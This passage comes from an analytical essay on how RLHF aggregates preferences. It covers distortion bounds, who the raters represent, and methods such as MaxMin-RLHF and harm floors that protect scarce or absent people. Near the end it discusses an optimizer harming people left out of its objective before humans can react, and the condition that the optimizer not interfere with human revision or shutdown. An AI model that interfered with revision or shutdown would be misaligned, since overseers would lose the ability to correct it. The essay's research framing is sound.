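The medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda score, but it also has the lowest total. If these numbers measure welfare, a utilitarian would say that training has lost a quarter of the available welfare. Someone who accepts maximin would say that training found the best answer, because either alternative leaves somebody at zero. Pooled RLHF therefore follows a voting rule and is not simply a utilitarian method with poor data. Depending on the case, that rule may agree with any of the social welfare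 functions or with none of them.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups have different favourites, and a third response is nobody's favourite. Raising the third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, so the other group now gets its favourite even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more labels wouldn't prevent this reversal.

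### A randomly drawn labeller

According to a proposition in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, pooled RLHF gives each person the same expected welfare as they would get if the system answered each query by picking one of its labellers at random and doing what that person would do. The result assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, that each prompt is as common in use as it was in training, and that the system chooses between two responses with the probabilities it learned from the labels.

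Training stops when changing the weight on any feature would no longer improve the fit. At that point, the system's choices contain, on average, as much of each feature as the labellers' choices do. If the labellers' choices average 40% jokes, so do the system's. Welfare depends only on these averages, so the system's choices and the labellers' choices produce the same welfare.

The developers therefore set everyone's weight when they decide who enters the pool and how many queries each person labels. Someone outside the pool is never drawn, so their weight is zero.

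An absent person doesn't necessarily fall to their floor. If Ann is absent, her welfare depends on how often she would agree with a randomly drawn labeller. If all queries matter equally to her, she does better than under a coin toss when she would agree on 80% of them, and worse when she would agree on only 30%. Joining a pool of 1,500 would hardly help her, since the system would follow her choice on about one query in 1,500. A strongly concave training objective can greatly protect a person with a very small weight, but under pooled RLHF, a group that supplies 1% of the labels gets the answer it prefers on only 1% of the queries where everyone else disagrees with it.

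Stronger optimization can make a minority's preferred response appear less often than the minority's share of raters. In the standard formula that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(t × r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's reward, and t sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose that the starting model gives two responses equal probability and that 1% of raters prefer the second. With t = 1, the second response appears 1% of the time, the same rate as if a randomly drawn labeller chose each response. With t = 2, it appears 0.01% of the time. As t grows, the procedure approaches majority rule, so the random-labeller result is close to the best case for a small minority.

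### Losses among people who are counted

Large losses would still be possible if the pool included everyone. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1. If a person's utilities for two responses differ by d, they pick the one with higher utility with probability σ(βd), so choices follow utility more closely when β is higher.

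Let β be 10, and suppose that 30 of 100 people get a utility of 1 from response x and 0 from y, while the other 70 get 0 from x and 0.1 from y. The 30 almost always choose x. The 70 have a much weaker preference and choose y only 73% of the time, but they are numerous enough that y wins 51% of all comparisons. A system that always gives y produces an average utility of 0.07, compared with 0.30 for x, so it loses 77% of the achievable welfare even though everyone has the same weight.

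Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out such losses if each person supplies only one comparison. Every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 on some population, which at β = 10 means losing about four fifths of the achievable welfare. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about β when β is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum of about β/2. It trains a model to produce responses that do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against any rival model.

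These are worst cases, and the losses in real populations may be smaller. *Algorithmic Impact* applied the random-labeller rule to people's choices about kidneys, donated food, trolley problems and language model responses, and the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. But among 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, some were worse off under RLHF than if the system had picked between responses at random.

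Halpern and colleagues describe a less excusable failure, in which training ranks one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. This can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. A real reward model can't score every response separately, because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons at once. Other comparisons can therefore have more influence on the fit than the one on which all the raters agree.

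Preference labels may also lack the information a developer needs to give priority to the worse off. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and half 1. The sums are equal, but maximin and the Nash product favour the first response. If each person compares the two once, the labels split evenly. They would also split evenly if both responses gave everyone 2, so the developer can't tell from the labels whether choosing the second response would hurt anyone.

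Halpern and colleagues survey results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. For example, if everyone answers the same question twice and any randomness in their answers is independent, indifferent people will contradict themselves half the time, while people with strong preferences almost never will. The developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment record this, but HH does not.

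Collecting more comparisons can't establish a meaningful zero for welfare. Adding 5 to Ann's welfare under every response wouldn't change any of her choices, but it could change whether she is the worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, preference data fully determine the ranking of responses only if the ranking uses a weighted sum of people's rewards. A developer who wants to use maximin or the Nash product has to set the zero some other way, or build it into the assumed form of people's utility.

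### Who is represented

The best recent evidence on how well models match people's preferences comes from Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses that differed in the values they expressed. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, while people's preferences varied widely within every country. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way. None of the five countries is in Africa, so the worldwide share could be quite different.

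A model can also match a whole population well while making large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of people choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people choose A overall. Of the 70 works they review on representing diverse preferences, only 29 specify both what the model should do about disagreement and which real people's responses would measure its success.

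*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that missing groups matter less than one might fear. Ten raters judged which of two actions was preferable in each of many scenarios, producing about 23,000 labels. The rate at which raters favoured actions displaying a given trait was similar across all recorded demographic groups. If people's preferences were this similar in general, an unrepresentative pool would do little damage. But groups with similar overall rates can still disagree about particular scenarios, and the comparison includes only groups that had members in the pool.

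Sana and colleagues' experiments suggest the opposite. They trained small language models on all of PRISM or on the panel of 145, and judged them by 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans helped write. The models trained on the panel of 145 came closer to the principles, and the difference grew with model size. The training method was the same, so the choice of raters had a noticeable effect.

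### Who writes the principles

A developer can also have a model judge responses against written principles, which reduces the need for human raters. These principles can account for people who never rated a response. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an 84-page document through which Anthropic hopes to instil values in Claude, including how to balance conflicting interests. Anthropic asks Claude to consider harm to third parties as well as to the people it is working for. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also lists preventing serious harm to people other than users among its goals.

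A principle like this can give an absent person a weight above zero, which pooling cannot do. The size of that weight depends on which interests the people who write the principles mention, and on how the model interprets a word like "harm". Coyne points out that the model's interpretation comes from its training text. If few people have written about a group, or if most of what they wrote is hostile, the model may misread the group's interests even when the principles cover them.

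The absent people have no part in writing an AI constitution and, in Whittington and MacRae's terms, have standing only through representatives they did not choose. Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee who helped write Claude's constitution, speaks as one of those representatives in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*.

According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic asked 81,000 people in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. This is more than 20 times the number of raters in Community Alignment, but everyone Anthropic asked was a Claude user. A group that doesn't use Claude would be missing from such a survey however many people it included.

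### What raters are for

Whether leaving a group out of the pool is a mistake depends on what the raters are supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three views of this, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

On the extension view, raters apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. InstructGPT's developers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Rejecting raters who disagree with the researchers makes sense on this view, and Coyne thinks that complaints about an unrepresentative pool miss the point. The result can still harm outsiders, because they count only as much as the designers care about them. A more diverse pool of raters wouldn't change that if they all followed the same instructions.

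On the evidence view, raters help the designers find something out, and leaving people out may make the result less accurate rather than less fair. How much accuracy is lost depends on the question. If the designers want to know what share of the public finds a joke offensive, omitting 1% of the public changes the answer by at most one percentage point. If they want to know whether a phrase is an insult to a small community, they may need only one rater who knows. But a random pool of 40 probably won't include anyone from that community, and even if it does, a majority vote can override the one informed rater by 39 to 1. For questions like this, recruiting people with relevant knowledge and giving their answers extra weight is more useful than matching each group's share of the population.

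On the authority view, raters resemble a small legislature. Their choices bind the designers because of whom the raters represent, even if the designers disagree. Coyne argues that raters can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the company has agreed to defer to them. A group that a fair lottery misses had the same chance of being chosen as everyone else, so it has a weaker complaint than a group the recruiters never tried to reach. Some people also think a minority should be guaranteed a voice even when its numbers are too small to earn one.

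Developers often mix these views in ways that undermine all of them. A company might recruit a representative panel and then remove the members who disagree with its staff, so that the panel is no longer representative. The company could still point to the panel when something goes wrong, which Coyne compares to laundering responsibility. He recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Designers would decide on tone, knowledgeable raters would judge facts such as medication doses, and a representative body would decide how a model should handle political controversies. I think this is right, but it leaves out people whom no sample can include, such as those who haven't been born.

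### Shared answers and scarce resources

The argument that an optimizer pushes omitted people to their floor applies only partly to a model that answers questions. It requires people to compete for the same thing, and many answers are like the medical leaflet that Ann and Bob could both read. Here Ann is more likely to suffer from neglect, for instance because the model handles her language badly. She and the raters do compete when they want different answers to the same prompt, but then the worst she usually gets is an answer that suits someone else.

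Developers also penalize the trained model for drifting from the starting model. They usually measure drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. If the divergence on a prompt is D, the probability of any set of responses can change by at most √(D/2). So if a person's utility lies between 0 and 1, their expected utility can fall by at most √(D/2) from its level under the starting model. This limit is 0.1 when D = 0.02, but when D = 2 it is 1, the full range of utility, and so no longer excludes any possible loss.

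Gölz and colleagues find that limiting drift makes RLHF's distortion worse. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it may be unbounded even at a fixed β if the developers don't draw the two responses in each comparison independently. This is consistent with the protection that the penalty provides, because distortion compares the trained model with the best model that stays within the same limit on drift. Training can miss nearly all of the available improvement without leaving anyone far below where they started.

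Both protections are weaker for an agent that allocates resources. Money, hospital beds and medicine are rival goods, and the drift penalty measures how much the probability of an action changes, regardless of what the action does. Suppose an agent has one dose of a medicine, and the starting model would give it to Ann or Bob with equal probability. Never giving it to Ann requires a divergence of only log 2, or about 0.69.

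If the reward is 1 higher when Bob gets the dose than when Ann does, the standard formula with t = 5 lowers Ann's chance of getting it from 50% to 0.7%. If Ann's welfare has no effect on the reward, her chance is the same whether the medicine would relieve her headache or save her life.

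## What can be done for people who are scarce or absent

A person's welfare can affect a reward only if someone can estimate it. Most available methods start from ratings that a neglected group has already supplied and try to keep the majority's ratings from outweighing them. A few could also protect people who have supplied no ratings, but these methods require strong assumptions.

### A reward model for each group

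*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that later work often uses as a baseline. Developers first sort the raters into a chosen number of clusters. They start with one reward model per cluster, assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each reward model on its own raters' comparisons, and repeat until the assignments settle. Then, at each step of training the language model, they compute each cluster's average reward from the model's current responses and adjust the model to raise the lowest average.

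The case for separate reward models rests partly on a lower bound on how badly a pooled model must fit a group. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − s), where s is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. Reducing s from 20% to 1% raises the bound by less than a quarter, while doubling ε doubles it. A small group whose preferences are close to everyone else's may therefore lose very little from pooling.

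In their main experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate raters with conflicting preferences and used the ratings to train Tulu2-7B, a small open language model. The table shows the results for the minority. Accuracy is how often the pooled reward model predicted the minority's choices on the first dataset. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by the minority's preferences, favoured the trained model's answer over the original model's.

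| Training | Accuracy | Win rate, dataset 1 | Win rate, dataset 2 | Win rate, dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 70% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 49% | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 45% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 42% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

Even a 2:1 majority made the pooled reward model slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting the minority's choices. The majority's win rates stayed between 52% and 58% under both pooled training and MaxMin-RLHF.

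However, MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of raters in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. In that row, the minority gains 8 percentage points on the first dataset and only 2 to 3 on the others. Each test used 50 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also scarce. They repeated a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues in which most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and the minority's results came close to the majority's only when that share reached about 20%. This happens because the error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of its number of comparisons, so a group with 100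 comparisons has about ten times the error of one with 10,000. Training may therefore give full priority to the right group but optimize for a poor estimate of what that group wants.

Their remedy is to learn part of the reward model from everyone's data. They assume that each group's preferences are a mixture of a few underlying traits, such as a liking for clarity or for brevity. They use all the data to identify the traits, and need a group's own comparisons only to estimate its mixture. If a reward model has 1,000 parameters but there are five traits, they have to estimate only four proportions from a small group's data, instead of 1,000 parameters. This improved win rates over MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% across tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. But nobody can learn a trait that only the minority has from the majority's comparisons, or estimate the proportions for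 a group that has supplied no comparisons.

Even with plenty of data, separate reward models don't serve all groups equally well. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. Training one reward model per cluster raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The three groups were equally large, so the experiment tests conflict between preferences rather than scarcity, and the researchers did not train a language model with the reward models.

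MaxMin-RLHF has two further problems that more data wouldn't solve. One is that developers have to choose the number of clusters. If they choose two and a few raters have a third kind of preference, the algorithm puts those raters in whichever cluster fits them less badly, where the other members outweigh them in the average.

Comparisons also can't establish a meaningful zero for welfare, so developers have to find another way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before they can tell which group is worst off. This problem is separate from the objections to maximin itself.

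### Choosing the welfare function openly

MaxMin-RLHF builds in one welfare function. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) separates learning what each party wants from deciding how to combine the results, and gives guarantees for the utilitarian sum, the Nash product and maximin.

In their example, half the population gets rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 from options A, B and C, and the other half gets 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled comparisons, each option beats each of the others half the time, so a pooled reward model can't identify B as the compromise. It may favor A or C by chance, and either option leaves half the people with nothing. If developers keep the two groups' comparisons separate, both the Nash product and maximin select B, but the sum still ranks all three options equally because each has an average reward of 1/2. So recording who gave each rating helps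 here only if the developers also choose a function that gives priority to the worse off.

The method handles limited data pessimistically. For each party, it calculates the range of reward functions that fit the party's comparisons, then scores a policy by the worst case in that range. Suppose two parties have an estimated reward of 0.6, with a margin of error of 0.1 for the larger party and 0.4 for the smaller. The pessimistic rewards are 0.5 and 0.2, so the smaller party gets more priority under the Nash product and all of it under maximin. But the smaller party's wide margin of error also makes it harder to tell which responses would help it. For a party with no comparisons, the range covers every possible preference, and the developers learn almost nothing about how to serve it.

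Some preferences don't fit any reward function, such as when a party favours A over B, B over C and C over A. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues look for a lottery over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against every alternative. If the three preferences in that cycle are equally strong, the lottery gives each response a one in three chance.

They take the list of parties and their weights as given, so someone has to decide who has standing before the method begins. They also assume honest feedback, but later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, which they discuss, shows that raters may gain by misreporting their preferences to procedures of this kind. Under maximin, for instance, a group could try to win priority by appearing worse off than it is.

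Developers who can't agree on a welfare function could compare several policies before choosing one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, compute a small portfolio of policies. For every welfare function in the power family, from the sum to maximin, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen fraction of the best possible equally distributed equivalent. In an application to a public health programme, three policies were enough to achieve 60%, and they benefited different age and education groups.

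With 100 people, the policy that is best at γ = 10 achieves at least 60% of the best possible maximin score. The number of policies needed for the other values of γ depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Every reward must be above zero, and the bound on the portfolio's size grows without limit as the lowest reward approaches zero, which is when the choice of γ matters most. Kim and colleagues' method also requires a reward function for every person or group, so a portfolio can show how a policy treats scarce people but not absent ones.

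### Spending a limited budget of labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use an AI model's predictions of people's preferences instead. These predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a social welfare function to decide whose real labels to buy.

Each person in the pool has a written profile and a set of comparisons. A person's score is one minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences, so a human label removes the error on that comparison. Before buying human labels, the method uses three other AI models to estimate which AI labels are likely to be wrong. Suppose the original model gives a 90% chance that someone prefers the first response. The expected squared error is 0.49 if the other models' average is 40%, and 0.09 if their average is also 90%,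 so a human label is more valuable in the first case.

The method then sums a concave function of each person's score, collects the label that would raise the total most, updates the score of the person that label is for, and repeats. This procedure finds the set of labels that maximizes the estimated total, because a label for one person doesn't change the value of labels for anyone else. Developers can also give extra weight to a group that is especially important for the application.

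In the main tests, the method obtained true labels for 20% of comparisons and used AI labels for the rest. It gave double weight to a random tenth of the people and used the equivalent of γ = 6. Ding and colleagues trained language models on this mixture, on AI labels alone, and on true labels alone. Models trained on AI labels alone predicted preferences less well than those trained on true labels alone, and the mixture recovered 75–86% of the difference. Two other ways of choosing which comparisons got true labels recovered 50–59% and 40–49%.

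These percentages make the improvement sound larger than it was. The method's lead over the better of the two alternatives was only 0.30 to 0.52 percentage points on the underlying accuracy score. The preferences were also synthetic, and acquiring a label meant revealing an answer already in the dataset. In a small test, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a given profile. The method's average rank was 2.30, against 2.75 for labels chosen at random and 2.31 for a model trained on all the true labels.

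Most of the benefit seems to come from finding labels that are likely to be wrong, rather than from the concave function. Without group weights, changing from a plain sum to γ = 6 raised the score of the worst-served tenth by 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. After training, each accuracy measure varied by at most 0.13 points across four welfare settings.

The effect is small partly because the method adds 0.5 to everyone's score before applying the power function, which keeps the function finite at zero. Before any human labels, the worst-served tenth scored about 0.77 and the average person about 0.82. With the shift and γ = 6, an improvement for someone at 0.77 counts only 1.26 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.82.

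The shift also prevents a tiny group from dominating the total. If one person in 100 is at zero and the others are at 1, the equally distributed equivalent is 0.67 on the original scale, whereas it would be zero without the shift. If only one person in a million is at zero, the equivalent with the shift is 0.9999. This is reasonable for dividing a labelling budget, since predicting someone's preferences poorly doesn't ruin their life. But a developer who used the same formula to measure welfare would give much less priority to the worst off than γ = 6 suggests.

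The method buys labels only for people already in the pool. It improved predictions for people whose labels it never had, but the trained model could use their profiles, which came from the same collections. Someone without a profile wouldn't benefit in this way. The method also doesn't reliably find a group whose preferences every AI model predicts badly. If all the models give a 90% chance to a preference that the person has only 10% of the time, the estimated error is 0.09 and the true error is 0.73, so the label looks hardly worth buying.

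### Harm floors

A designer can also keep the utilitarian sum and add a minimum for each person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies this approach, which it calls harm-bounded alignment. The system maximizes a weighted sum of welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor that the designer sets separately from the physical floor b.

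Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare has the same effect as giving extra weight in the sum to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. Everyone else's weight stays the same. Suppose Ann and Bob can have any welfare levels whose squares add up to 2 or less, and the objective counts only Bob. Without a minimum, Bob gets 1.41 and Ann gets 0. If Ann is guaranteed 0.5, Bob gets 1.32, as he would if the objective gave Ann a weight of 0.38 and Bob a weight of 1. If Ann is guaranteed 1, both get 1, and her effective weight equals Bob's.

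A harm floor can therefore give positive weight to someone who started with none, unlike distributionally robust optimization, which only multiplies existing weights. The designer still needs to know enough about Ann to tell whether her welfare is above the minimum. If she has supplied no ratings, someone else has to estimate her preferences, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

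The designer also has to choose a minimum that the system can achieve for everyone at once. The paper measures welfare relative to a system that picks between two responses at random, so a minimum of zero is always possible, but a higher one may not be. If two people have exactly opposite preferences, one can rise above zero only if the other falls below it. The highest achievable minimum is the maximin score, and requiring it selects the maximin outcome with the highest weighted sum.

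A more flexible version allows a person to lose if average welfare rises enough. With its parameter at 0.5, no one may lose more than the gain in average welfare. This rules out the linear example with 100 people, in which one person loses 0.99 and the average doesn't change. With the parameter at 0.9, a person could lose up to nine times the gain in the average.

*Algorithmic Impact* tests harm floors on 2,387 raters from the Community Alignment dataset. It estimates each rater's preferences from their own choices, using 15 features of the responses. Pooled RLHF, the plain sum and the random-labeller rule all left some raters worse off than random choice would have. Harm floors kept every rater at or above the chosen minimum, but average welfare dropped, and higher minimums made the drop larger. A few raters whose floors were binding accounted for nearly all of this drop.

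Removing one of these protected raters from the dataset benefits everyone else. Developers who report the average welfare of the remaining raters therefore have a reason to drop the people the floors protect. A fixed list of who counts would prevent this, just as it prevents an optimizer from raising an average by letting people die.

The results also depend on estimates that may be wrong for any given person. The preference model predicted about 75% of raters' choices on comparisons it hadn't seen. The researchers also split the data randomly in half and used each half to estimate how each rater's participation affected the others. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Raters with fewer than 20 responses were left out, so they had no floor.

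### Holding absent people at their present level

For people with no ratings, an alternative is to forbid the optimizer from changing their lives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse this as a remedy for omitted attributes. The optimizer keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value and maximizes the evaluating function over the others. Any gain in the training objective is then an equal gain in the evaluating function, because the omitted attributes have not changed.

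Suppose again that people take the place of attributes, and that Ann, Bob and Carl can have any welfare levels whose squares add up to 12 or less. All three start at 1, and an optimizer maximizes the total welfare of the people it counts.

| Rule | Ann | Bob | Carl | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Omit Ann | 0 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4.90 | 0 |
| Hold Ann at 1 | 1 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 5.69 | 1 |
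| Count everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Bob and Carl get only slightly less when Ann is held at 1 than when she is omitted, and the total is 95% of the best possible. But Ann gets only half of what a complete objective would give her. The rule keeps the optimizer from making people worse off, but it doesn't improve the position they started in, so if Ann had started at her floor, it would have left her there.

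A better rule for people would let Ann's welfare rise but not fall. This harm floor, set at her present level, would allow an optimizer to clean the town's air for Bob even though Ann also benefits.

Both versions require the optimizer to know what affects Ann, which is difficult if she was left out of the objective because people know so little about her. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Researchers working on limiting an AI system's impact usually try to restrict changes to the world as a whole instead. That could protect people nobody has thought of, but it would also block many useful changes. With billions of people omitted, almost any large project lowers someone's welfare slightly, so a strict rule would forbid it.

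The meaning of "present level" is also unclear when people's lives are changing anyway. If Ann has a worsening illness, keeping her at today's level requires treating her, while leaving her alone lets her decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the world with how it would be if the AI system didn't exist. By that standard, the optimizer is allowed to let Ann decline but not to make her illness worse.

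Future people have no present level of welfare to preserve, but a designer could hold constant some of the things their welfare will depend on, such as the climate and the soil. The designer doesn't need to know who they will be, but has to assume that they will need much the same things as people do now.

### Revising who is mentioned

The other remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to change the objective as the optimizer works. At regular intervals, a human looks at the state of the world, then either gives the optimizer a new objective or switches it off. Each objective can include only some of the attributes, perhaps because measuring them all is too expensive.

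If the optimizer can behave in any way that raises its objective, revising that objective doesn't help. The optimizer could destroy an enormous amount of Ann's welfare for a tiny gain to Bob before anyone has time to react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. To get a better result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it takes from people left out of its objective only what it uses to benefit those included.

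The human should then mention the people with the highest sensitivity. A person's sensitivity is how much the evaluating function gains per unit of resources spent on them. Small transfers of resources from unmentioned people to mentioned ones will do more good than harm. The gains shrink as the sensitivities converge, and the human has to change the list of mentioned people before further transfers do more harm than good.

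Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl have welfare levels of 1, 2 and 3, the squares of these levels cannot add up to more than their current total of 14, and the objective can mention only two of the three people. When social welfare is the sum of the three levels, sensitivity is highest for the people with the lowest welfare, because raising their welfare takes fewer resources. The human therefore mentions Ann and Bob. If nobody revises the list, Carl ends up at 0 and the others at 2.65 each, and the total falls from 6 to 5.29. If the human revises it in time, the total can rise to at most 6.48, with everyone at 2.16.

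Which people this rule puts on the list depends on the evaluating function. When welfare passes between people at a constant rate, everyone has the same sensitivity under the sum, so the rule gives no reason to mention anyone in particular. Under a prioritarian function, the worst-off people have the highest sensitivity and go on the list. Maximin isn't smooth enough for the theorem to cover, but a human applying maximin would also want to mention whoever is worst off.

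The faster the optimizer works, the more often the human must revise the objective. If people's welfare levels can move a combined distance of 0.1 a day, and gains are guaranteed only within 0.3 of the current state, the human must revise the objective at least every three days. A much faster optimizer could do damage between revisions, and some damage, such as a death, is permanent. The optimizer must also not interfere with the human's ability to revise the objective or switch the optimizer off.

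Revision alone guarantees an improvement but not the best outcome. To reach the best outcome, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine both remedies. At each step, the objective includes only the people with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the optimizer holds everyone else constant. In the same example, the method starts with Ann and Carl, who move from 1 and 3 to 2.24 each while Bob stays at 2. It then pairs Bob with one of them, bringing both to 2.12. Further steps bring all three closer to 2.16.

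For people, this combination requires someone to compare the welfare of everyone who counts, including those the objective doesn't currently mention. It can help someone the designers left out for simplicity, but not someone whose existence or needs nobody has noticed. Carl might also object to being lowered from 3 to 2.16, since the guarantee covers the evaluating function and not each individual.

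### Comparing the methods

| Method | What developers need | Main weakness | Help for someone with no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Several comparisons from each rater | Works poorly for scarce groups | None |
| Shared traits (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Comparisons from each group, and traits the groups have in common | Misses traits unique to a small group | None |
| Multi-party RLHF | Known parties, with agreed weights | Parties may gain by misreporting | Almost none, even if someone lists them as a party |
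| Welfare-aware acquisition | A pool of people with profiles, and several AI models | Misses mistakes that all the models share | Some, if they have a profile similar to others in the pool |
| Harm floors | An estimate of each person's preferences | Lowers the average, and gives developers a reason to drop protected people | Yes, if someone else can estimate their preferences |
| Holding people at their present level | Knowledge of what affects them | Preserves bad situations | Yes, if they already exist |
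| Revising the objective | Regular checks on everyone, and a slow, efficient optimizer | Allows harm between revisions | Yes, once someone notices them |
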